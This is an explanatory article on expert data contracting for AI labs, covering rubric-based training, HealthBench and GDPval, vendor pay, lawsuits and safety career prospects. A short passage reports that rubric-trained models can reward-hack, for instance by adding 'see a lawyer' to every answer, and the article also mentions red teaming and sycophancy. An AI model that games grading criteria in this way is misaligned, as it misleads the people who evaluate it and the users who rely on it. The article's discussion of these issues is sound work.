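# Expert data contracting for frontier AI labs as a career route

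## What expert data contractors do for AI labs

Expert data contracting is short-term paid work in which doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals write and grade the material companies use to train and test AI models. Most of the money comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A data vendor, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI or Handshake, usually recruits and manages the contractors and sells their work to the labs.

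A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have disclosed about their training, explains that this leaves the model fluent and knowledgeable but poor at understanding what a user wants. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers and acts. Contractors contribute to post-training and to the tests labs use to evaluate the result.

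For the first chatbots, labs relied largely on generalists, who wrote example responses and rated the model's attempts. Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that these chatbots sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. To create such checks, labs have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field contains. They need professionals because people without clinical training, for example, can usually tell which of two answers about a drug interaction reads better but not which would harm the patient.

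People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about this work. Some see it as a source of income, some as a way into a career in AI safety, and some as a contribution to the systems that worry them. One contract can be all three, and how far each is true depends a good deal on what the contractor produces and where that work is used.

### From the lab's request to the finished data

According to Chalkidis, a project begins when the lab's development team decides what behaviour it wants from the model. The team then decides what form the human feedback will take, and finally whether to recruit people itself or use a vendor. If it uses a vendor, the vendor gives the project a code name and instructions, and looks for people with the right background.

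Dzieza follows one of them, a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer at Mercor questioned her about her CV. Some weeks later she received an email offering her work if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. Each wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, then the ideal answer, then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and the finished work then went to reviewers. Lab staff may filter such data again before training on it.

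Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and her managers spoke only of "the client". This is normal in the industry. According to 凤凰网, contracts forbid contractors who work out the client's identity from telling anyone, even colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement lets contractors say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Contractors have to guess the rest from small clues, such as the team name "management consulting world No. 133", which presumably means there are at least 132 other teams like it.

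Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, most of them under pseudonyms, but they are a small fraction of a very large workforce. The companies' public documentation is also limited. Chalkidis reviewed it for six model families and found that companies mostly explain how they collect preference data but give little detail on how they select and train the people who supply it.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. Those contractors almost certainly know who the client is. Most other contractors can't find out, for example, whether their work will go into a safety test or the next product.

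### What contractors make

The simplest product is a prompt with an ideal answer, known in the trade as a golden output. The lab trains the model to produce answers like it. For some projects, the expert also writes a reasoning trace, which explains every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This gives the model a pattern to follow on similar problems.

In a preference comparison, the model produces two or more answers and the contractor judges which is best. Labs commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's report read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as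 human. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers to one task. It breaks the expert's judgement into points that another person or model can check one at a time. Labs often want rubrics only for tasks that the current model fails, so vendors ask experts for such tasks, known as "stumpers". Finding them takes patience. A model may solve advanced physics problems and still tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet.

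Training environments are more elaborate. They are simulated workplaces or pieces of software in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. In what Mercor calls world-building, a group of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-plays a real team, with its own email accounts, calendars and chat application. One scenario involved a mining company considering a move into data centres. The group may produce a hundred or more files, including meeting notes, presentations and financial forecasts. A second group then uses the files to look for tasks that a model fails when working inside the imaginary company, and writes the golden outputs and rubrics for those tasks.

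Evaluation data can look exactly like the material above, but the lab uses it to score the model and, at least in principle, does not train on it. Red teaming is the search for bad behaviour so that the lab can fix it. Mercor's *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide* describes contractors who write prompts to probe a model's limits and flag harmful output. Experts also do red teaming. About a third of the examples in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of how well models help clinicians, come from physicians who were trying to make models fail (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). The test covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

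### How a rubric becomes a training signal

Gunjal and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer either meets it or does not:

**score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights**

In symbols, r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a user in the United States writes, "My old employer says I can't work for a competitor for two years. Is that enforceable?" An employment lawyer writes five criteria, and the model produces two answers.

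| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the result depends on which state's law applies | 6 | met | not met |
| Cites no invented case or statute | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains that courts look at the length, area and scope of the ban | 4 | met | met |
| Asks for the exact wording of the clause | 3 | not met | met |
| Advises seeing a lawyer before taking the new job | 2 | met | not met |
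| **Score** | **20** | **17/20 = 0.85** | **7/20 = 0.35** |

Answer B might well be more polished, and its confident tone and impressive but fictitious precedent could win it a quick preference comparison. It loses points under the rubric because the lawyer has decided in advance what matters and how much.

Labs then use the scores for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model, the judge, scored each answer between 0 and 1 against the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to the same prompt with each other. If A and B were the only two answers, their average would be 0.60, with A 0.25 above it and B 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like A more probable and answers like B less probable. This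 also suggests why labs pay for stumpers, because the algorithm can't learn from differences in score if all 16 answers get full marks.

Checking code is the simplest case of the same formula. The only criterion is that the program passes its test, its weight is 1, and no expert is needed. The expert's rubric extends the method to work that a computer cannot check by itself. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and the judge model can apply it to thousands of answers that the lawyer will never see.

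Models sometimes draft rubrics instead of experts. Gunjal and colleagues had other models draft most of theirs from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. For a training run in *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated the criteria, a little over seven yes-or-no points per prompt. The judge can score each point separately or read the whole list and give one overall rating, which worked somewhat better in the Scale AI tests.

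The wording of a rubric matters a great deal, and part of the expert's job is to anticipate how a model might exploit it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists "linguistic reward hacking" among the open problems. A model trained with rubrics may learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion but miss its point, for example by adding "see a lawyer" to every answer.

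### Two expert-made tests: HealthBench and GDPval

Most of what contractors produce stays secret, so the tests that labs publish give the best view of it. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped to build it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the test has 48,562 separate grading criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and that the physicians between them speak 49 languages and cover 26 specialties. Some of the conversations came from models and others from people trying to expose models' mistakes. They cover seven themes, including emergencies, global health and answering under uncertainty.

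Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test in a UK government software library, gives an example in which a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 7 points for safety monitoring instructions, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin and 4 for sending her to her own doctor about doses. It loses 8 for made-up clinical information and 2 for needless complexity. HealthBench's formula differs slightly from the one above because it divides by the positive points only, here 22. An answer that earns all 22 points but invents a clinical fact scores (22 − 8)/22, or about 0.64. An answer that loses more points than it earns scores below zero.

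A judge model does the marking. HealthBench has a separate part for checking the judge, with about 60,000 verdicts to compare with those of physicians. Another subset includes only 34 critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers far more of the economy. It starts from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selects the occupations with the highest total earnings whose work is done mostly on a computer. It includes 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to property managers and film editors. Contributors needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

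Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work an expert produced in response. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take several weeks. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other professionals from the same occupation ranked human and model work without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour, yet the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which suggests that professional work leaves considerable room for judgement. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style. The paper thanks OpenAI's "vendor partners", so at least part of this work appears to have come through the supply chain described above.

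Material written to test models can also be used to train them. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced GDPval, reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on the test, and it did. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and held back 1,000 for evaluation. A physician who is willing to write tests but not training data has no guarantee that the tests won't be used for training.

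### Labellers, lab staff and safety organisations

In older data work, people tagged images, sorted text into categories or screened posts for low pay, with no credentials required. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) contrasts that rote work with the professional gigs that spread during 2026. The two overlap more than the vendors' advertising suggests, and a degree does not guarantee expert work. Dzieza met a former online tutor who marked, to the millisecond, where speakers in audio clips start and stop, and an aspiring screenwriter who was assigned to ask a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans.

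Salaried human-data staff inside a lab do a different job from contractors, even when they handle the same files. They decide what the model should learn, write the guidelines, choose the vendor, filter the data the vendor returns and decide how to use it. These are roughly the steps in Chalkidis's outline, and a contractor sees only one of them. Staff also know what the data is for and can see whether it worked.

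Safety organisations can also commission experts. These are nonprofits and public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities or study how to control them. The task may be identical to one for an AI lab, such as a set of hard virology questions, but the buyer has no commercial model to improve. A contractor who knows who the buyer is can at least ask about the purpose. Applicants can't identify the buyer from the safety label on some vendor listings, because it describes only the task.

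### The vendors in late 2026

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers. It switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data when AI developers kept asking for them. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the chief executive's announcement of 10 November, gives the latest funding round as $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as does *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Malone's article gives $250 million and $10 billion, but the $10 billion is the valuation from the previous round, in October 2025.

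Foody also says the company's network includes more than five million experts. Dzieza's report gives a more informative figure from earlier in the year, about 30,000 professionals working on the platform in a given week.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year before, according to a financial document obtained by The Information, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it as of July.

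Mercor's rivals publish less than it does about their finances but more about their contractors. Scale AI, an established supplier to the big technology companies, advertises more than 700,000 contractors with degrees. Surge AI, which concentrates on preference data, says its experts include Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, began steering them towards data work in 2025. AfterQuery, a smaller firm, recruits engineers, PhDs, and finance and legal professionals to write prompts that are hard for models.

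Mercor is now trying to depend less on the labs. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had rebuilt hundreds of business applications as training environments for AI models. It expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and ordinary businesses and AI start-ups to supply the rest. Mercor also sees a great deal left to measure. Its paper *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 208 of 923 US occupations that include a task with at least five test prompts, though Mercor sells the missing tests and chose which existing ones to count. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers. If it does, a contractor's next client could be a bank, a start-up or a lab in China, and the contractor may not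 know which.

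## The work as a source of income

The simplest view of expert data contracting is that it is just a source of income, with no other career benefit and no particular moral weight. Someone who sees it this way needs to know only whether the pay is good and dependable. The hourly rate is often very good, but few contractors can count on the hours.

### Advertised rates

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. These are the highest-paying listings. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily analysis of platforms' listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers a wider range. On 4 December 2026 it included 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the platforms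 with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of the pay gap between platforms may reflect where each one recruits, but a large gap remains among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance combined, the median for those jobs is $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The choice of platform can therefore affect pay more than the choice between medicine and law. The median for US residents is $90 in mathematics and science. It is also $90 in red teaming and AI safety, although Mercor's median in that field is $50.

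These are offers, and they don't show how many hours a contractor will get.

### What contractors receive

In July 2026 Lora Kelley reported for The New York Times, in an article reprinted as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. The average is easy to work out:

**$4,000,000 ÷ 30,000 people ≈ $133 a day, or about $930 a week**

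Earning that amount at $90 an hour takes a little over ten hours. It would be a good second income for most people, but a low income for a professional with no other job.

The average over a longer period may be lower. According to 茄子, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid out roughly two-thirds of it. That comes to about $2.3 million a day, or $530 a week for each of 30,000 people. Mercor was growing fast, so its payments in July could well have been above the half-year average, but growth may not explain the whole difference.

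Either average could hide a very unequal distribution. Suppose 3,000 specialists earn $5,000 a week and the other 27,000 contractors earn $480. The average is still about $930, though nobody earns close to that. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives a real example of unequal pay, in which a radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. The average also excludes anyone who earned nothing, which in any given week includes most of the millions of people in Mercor's network.

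The advertised rate applies only to the hours the vendor pays for. For example, a chemist might accept a project at $90 an hour, and the client might pause it after three weeks.

| Activity | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten applications, each with a half-hour AI interview | 5 | $0 |
| Onboarding and qualifying tests | 4 | $0 |
| Reading instructions off the clock | 3 | $0 |
| Waiting online for tasks to appear | 8 | $0 |
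| Paid tasks | 30 | $2,700 |
| **Total** | **50** | **$2,700** |

The chemist has earned $54 an hour, 40% less than the advertised rate. Applications and onboarding take nine hours however long the project lasts, so hourly earnings depend heavily on its length. The chemist would earn about $86 an hour if the project ran for 200 paid hours with no waiting or unpaid reading, but $45 if the client cancelled after ten paid hours and one hour of waiting. From these earnings, a contractor in the United States must pay both the worker's and the employer's share of payroll tax, and buy health insurance if no other job provides it.

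Some vendors pay for onboarding, and many contractors get a project on their first application. Others do worse than the chemist. Katya, a former journalist whose recruitment by Mercor is described at the start of Josh Dzieza's investigation, applied for dozens of projects and got three.

### Why projects stop and pay falls

Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, reposted in English under the title *你可能會是下個目標*, is the fullest account of conditions. Besides the 30 or so workers, Dzieza interviewed industry managers and a lawyer who is suing several vendors. Longreads excerpted a first-hand account by screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and dismissed on seven projects between February and April 2026. Each time, the Slack channel and documents disappeared with no message or explanation. People with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a reporter or write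 an essay, so these accounts can't show how common such treatment is. Measuring that would take a survey that separated experts from general annotators, because their pay and alternatives are so different.

The accounts agree that the main problem is work starting and stopping without warning. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and the client cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment.

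People across the industry gave Dzieza the same explanation for paused projects and pay cuts. A lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry, so it asks a vendor for chemists. They work until there is enough data for a first batch, then the vendor pauses the project while the lab tests whether the data helped. The lab may then change its request slightly, and if the new tasks take longer, the price the vendor quoted is now too low. The vendor then cuts pay or asks people to work faster. Later the lab may decide that it needs only organic chemists, or no chemists at all. Vendors often get little notice of these changes. They owe independent contractors no holiday, overtime or unemployment benefits, so it costs them almost nothing to keep many people waiting for work.

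Nearly every worker in the feature said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first for almost identical work, and she also had to find prompts that defeated the model. A retail expert's target time for a task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. About 5,000 contractors were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project early and invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16, which was below California's minimum wage. Tagging videos isn't expert work, but one of the contractors was an illustrator in her fifties who had lost most of her usual work.

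Monitoring software adds to the pressure. Mercor contractors install a program called Insightful, which records their computer activity and how long they take. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the tasks, which would ruin the data they sell. The monitoring also leads contractors to work unpaid. Chris, a television producer, switched Insightful off while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over its target time, because colleagues who admitted to going over were gone from the project the next day.

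Work can also run out as a model improves, because experts who are paid to find its weaknesses have fewer left to find. A linguist with a master's degree had a year of steady work writing rubrics for questions that a model couldn't answer. Late in 2025 such questions became hard to find, even about obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The linguist went from writing three or four rubrics a week to barely one, then the project ended, and five months later the linguist still had no new project. By late 2025, demand had moved from linguistics to medicine, human resources and teaching.

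Contractors have little power to resist any of this. Confidentiality agreements stop them from showing their work to rival vendors, so they can't easily use their experience to ask for higher pay. Economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that whole professions could end up undercutting one another to sell their knowledge. He thinks they may need something like a union that owns the data collectively.

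### Lawsuits over pay and personal data

Most of the pay lawsuits depend on whether the contractors are legally employees. If they are, the vendor owes them at least the minimum wage, plus overtime and breaks where the law requires them. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these conditions: it does not control the work, the work is outside its usual business, and the worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

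The case that has gone furthest is *McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used automated systems to reduce payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). It also alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court preliminarily approved the settlement, according to law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The fund covers people, including non-experts, who worked for Scale AI while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Split equally among 10,000 people, it would come to $1,250 each before legal fees. Because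 the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees.

Mercor is still contesting the lawsuits against it. By March 2026 it faced three proposed class actions, one of which, according to Dzieza, alleges that a contractor accepted a project only to discover that it involved recording sexually explicit scripts. In May a further suit, *White v. Mercor*, accused the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor asked the federal court in Texas to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and usually requires workers to bring claims individually, which makes small claims hardly worth pursuing. The US Labor Department released a final rule on contractor status in November,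 but federal rules don't replace California's stricter test.

A separate group of lawsuits concerns the security breach at Mercor in March 2026. Intruders reportedly got in through a weakness connected with LiteLLM, an open-source software package, and took several terabytes of data, according to *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs. At least seven class actions had followed by 22 April, according to Bindley's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*. One of them alleges that the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people and that Mercor lacked basic protections, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. The breach itself is established, but the negligence and the number of people affected are allegations.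 Contractors take on this kind of risk when they apply, because they hand over a CV, a recorded interview and details for a background check before earning anything. They could also lose work, because Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after the breach.

### The vendors' replies and the contented contractors

Mercor doesn't dispute that projects stop suddenly. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as the client's needs change, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as it can. Hagberg's point is fair, and contractors would be wise not to count on a project lasting, but it doesn't explain why pay for the same job fell from $21 an hour to $16 from one week to the next.

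Many contractors are happy with the arrangement. Mercor contractors called the pay excellent, and one expected never to earn as much again, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished as *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month. Even Katya enjoyed her first project and thought it paid very well. Some of the work also lasts for months. According to Futurism, video editor Katie Williams had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months when The Wall Street Journal interviewed her.

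Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, predicts that training AI will become a prestigious career. Demand is growing. Data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States, according to PYMNTS, and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. But the jobs can still be short and unreliable. On Surge AI's own work platform, contractors are often dismissed without being told. They log in to find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". For the work to become the kind of career Chen predicts, good contractors would need a way to build a reputation and carry it from one project to the next.

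### For whom the income works

The income works best for someone who already has another job. Melania Poonacha, a paediatric hospitalist in San Francisco, logs ten hours a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). People in that position lose only some extra income when a project is cancelled, have their main job to fill the time between tasks, and can turn down a bad rate. The main precautions are to check that the employer allows outside work and to set money aside for tax.

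It can also work for someone saving for a career change, such as a scientist who wants six months without pay to retrain. Suppose the goal is $24,000, and tax takes 30% of the earnings. A person who keeps a regular job and does ten hours a week at $90 saves about $2,700 a month and reaches the goal in nearly nine months. A person who has left the regular job and earns the playwright's $10,000 a month keeps $7,000 after tax, spends $4,000 on living costs and reaches it in eight. The second person gains less than a month by giving up a salary, and would have to start spending the savings as soon as the project stopped, so keeping the regular job is the better plan for most people. It's also safer to count only money already received, and to set the date for the career change after reaching the target.

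Even at a high hourly rate, this income is hard to depend on because the work arrives unpredictably. Chris, who had no other income, waited months between projects without hearing anything. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother who also needed the money, raced to finish tasks that appeared at seven in the evening, when her child was home. Someone living on this work needs to have several months' expenses saved, hold accounts with more than one vendor and keep looking for steadier work. Katya eventually applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours from week to week.

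## Whether the work leads to a career in AI safety

Some people accept the unreliable hours because they hope the work will lead to a job in AI safety. They see it as a way to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve their later options. *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety* is a typical listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their careers. The job pays $30 to $50 an hour for four to six weeks of trying to make a frontier model misbehave, and the site files it under "Skill-building & building career capital".

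Almost any job builds some career capital, so contracting is a good route into safety only if it gives people more of what safety employers value than they would get by spending the same hours elsewhere. Someone who contracts for ten hours a week over three months works about 130 hours. In that time, they could instead take a 30-hour course on AI risk and spend 100 hours on a small research project with a public write-up.

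### The 2022 argument for data work

The idea that data work could be a safety career is older than the boom in expert contracting. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, made the case for it in a 2022 career review, *Data collection for AI alignment*. The nonprofit recommends this path only to people who suit it especially well, and labels the review a "shallow investigation".

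Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and several proposals at the time depended on careful human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The judge may not know the answer, but might still recognise a flaw in one system's argument once the other points it out. This fails if the judge prefers whichever system is more persuasive, so researchers needed people who could tell whether a criticism was sound. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI systems to answer, and the combined answers help train a better system. If the person breaks the question down carelessly at the start, all the later steps can go wrong.

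These tasks require care more than professional expertise. Alignment researcher Beth Barnes wrote in 2022 that such schemes can't work unless people reliably read and follow the instructions. Barnes expected less lasting benefit from hiring educated workers for what they know, such as that a common misconception is false. Much of today's expert contracting is closer to hiring for knowledge, because labs pay a doctor mainly for knowing the right medical answer.

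80,000 Hours recommends designing and running data collection, which is a different job from completing the tasks. It involves finding suitable contractors, writing their instructions, setting their pay, designing the interface and catching bad data. The best candidates have experience with surveys or social science experiments and know some machine learning and programming. A contractor who follows someone else's instructions gets little practice at this. 80,000 Hours also suggests joining labelling teams at machine learning companies as a quick way to gain experience and promotion, because few people want those jobs. But that depends on the company being able to promote good labellers, and Mercor tells its contractors that it can't convert a contract into full-time employment.

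In the summer of 2022, Matt Putz and Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, looked into the demand for this work. They were recent graduates thinking of founding a company to supply alignment researchers with data from highly skilled people. They interviewed about 15 researchers, most of whom used human data (L Rudolf L and Putz, 2022, *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*). They asked mainly about past problems and what the researchers had done to solve them, because people can easily praise an idea they would never pay for.

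The researchers found data collection a burden. One person at OpenAI estimated that it took 60% of the team's effort on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Another researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback. But that researcher had not tried Surge AI, and the people who had were mostly happy with it. No lab treated human data as a bottleneck that it would put great effort into fixing. Laine and Putz thought that even if their company did unusually well, it would have only about ten staff after five years, so they dropped the idea.

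They still thought expertise in human data could make a good career, and suggested joining a lab's data team or Surge. They reported that one senior alignment researcher would be interested in hiring people who had held a senior role at Surge. This is the most direct evidence that a safety employer might value vendor experience, but it is four years old and concerns senior staff, not contractors.

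Laine and Putz expected human feedback to become a much bigger business, and it did. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes how Surge came to sell experts' rubrics and red teaming as well as simple comparisons. Alignment research on the quality of human data remains small, with perhaps 20 to 50 full-time people, according to Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment*. There are now more jobs running data projects, but many are at vendors. Mercor recruits new graduates for these jobs and considers them for promotion after about six to twelve months. Nancy Fairbank left her work as a lawyer to lead projects there, as she explains in *Why I Joined Mercor* (2025). These staff learn most of the skills 80,000 Hours had in mind, though they use them on whatever data the client orders.

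### Skills and knowledge of how models fail

Writing rubrics teaches contractors to be precise and to anticipate loopholes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, looks for similar skills. Applicants for its *Task Development Engineer* contract role, advertised in August 2026, must be good at spotting ambiguous or badly specified tasks. But they also need several years of software engineering and experience of building hard evaluations, which writing rubrics alone doesn't provide.

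Experts who look for questions that stump models see many failures, sometimes in unreleased models. However, they may not know which model they are testing, how often it makes the same mistake or whether the lab later fixed it. A safety researcher has to turn a strange answer into a measurement by repeating the question, varying the wording and comparing several models. Contractors can practise this in their own time on public models and publish the results.

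### Contacts and the safety listings

Contacts would be a better reason to take a contract, and Mercor's safety listings seem to offer them. A July 2026 listing, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, pays $70 to $84 an hour for finding weaknesses in areas such as biosecurity, fraud and cybersecurity. Mercor promises work "alongside leading AI researchers and safety teams", but doesn't explain what that involves. A weekly call with the lab's safety team could be very valuable, but contractors on a large, anonymous project like Katya's are unlikely to make any contacts at the lab.

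This job is also hard to get without relevant experience. Mercor asks for at least five years in AI safety, cybersecurity, life sciences or a related field, plus experience testing frontier models or writing prompts to attack them. Another Mercor role, reposted by hackajob as *AI Safety Practitioner (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, is open to people with law or biology degrees, but Mercor asks for five years' experience there too.

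An older listing, Mercor's *AI Evaluation*, is open to more people. Mercor offers "safety specialists" $47 to $90 an hour, requires no annotation experience and promises experience in a fast-growing field. But its examples of suitable past job titles include "AI Safety Fellow" and "Research Engineer", so it hoped to recruit at least some people who had already begun working in AI safety.

The contracts make it harder to turn contacts into a job. A version of Mercor's *Terms of service* bars workers from taking a job, even an unpaid one, with any organisation Mercor introduces them to. The ban lasts two years after the engagement unless Mercor agrees otherwise in writing. Current contracts may differ, and such a ban may not be enforceable everywhere, but anyone who hopes the client will hire them should check for one. Mercor lets people read each agreement before they sign it, but won't change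 the terms. Its support staff also can't reverse a project team's decision to remove someone.

Smaller companies may offer contractors closer contact with their founders. In 2025, Trajectory Labs advertised a two-month red-teaming contract that paid $50 to $80 an hour and involved working directly with its founders, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. A founder who has worked with someone for two months can write a useful reference. The company has also advertised a full-time red-teaming job, which a good contractor might have been able to apply for.

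### Credentials and confidentiality

Contractors can put the work on a CV, but they can't show much of it. Under Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies*, they must keep the client's name secret and may not post anything from a completed task or reuse the work elsewhere. The *LinkedIn guidelines* of another vendor, micro1, also forbid sharing evaluation criteria, prompts or detailed descriptions of the workflow.

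Some contractors know who the client is. Mercor's *Data Analysis Expert* tells applicants that each project's listing names the client. Knowing the client helps them decide whether to take the job, but they still can't put the client's name on LinkedIn.

Suppose one applicant for a job testing models has spent 130 hours writing rubrics for "a leading AI lab", while another has published 20 test questions, the code that scores the answers and a short analysis of why models fail six of them. The employer can check the second applicant's work in an afternoon but has to take the first applicant's word for the quality of the rubrics. One real contractor's portfolio page, *AI Training Contributor*, describes work for "leading AI labs" in a team of 200. An employer can't tell from this how good the person was compared with the rest of the team.

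Mercor doesn't write employment verification letters, but contractors can download an engagement letter confirming they took part in a project. Contractors can also endorse one another on Mercor's platform. An endorsement might help a contractor get another Mercor project, but it would do little to persuade a safety organisation that doesn't know the person who wrote it.

### What safety organisations look for

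In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, mostly about technical work. The organisations were very cautious about hiring because they had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from someone they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. However, frontier labs do consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, for safety research, which could help contractors.

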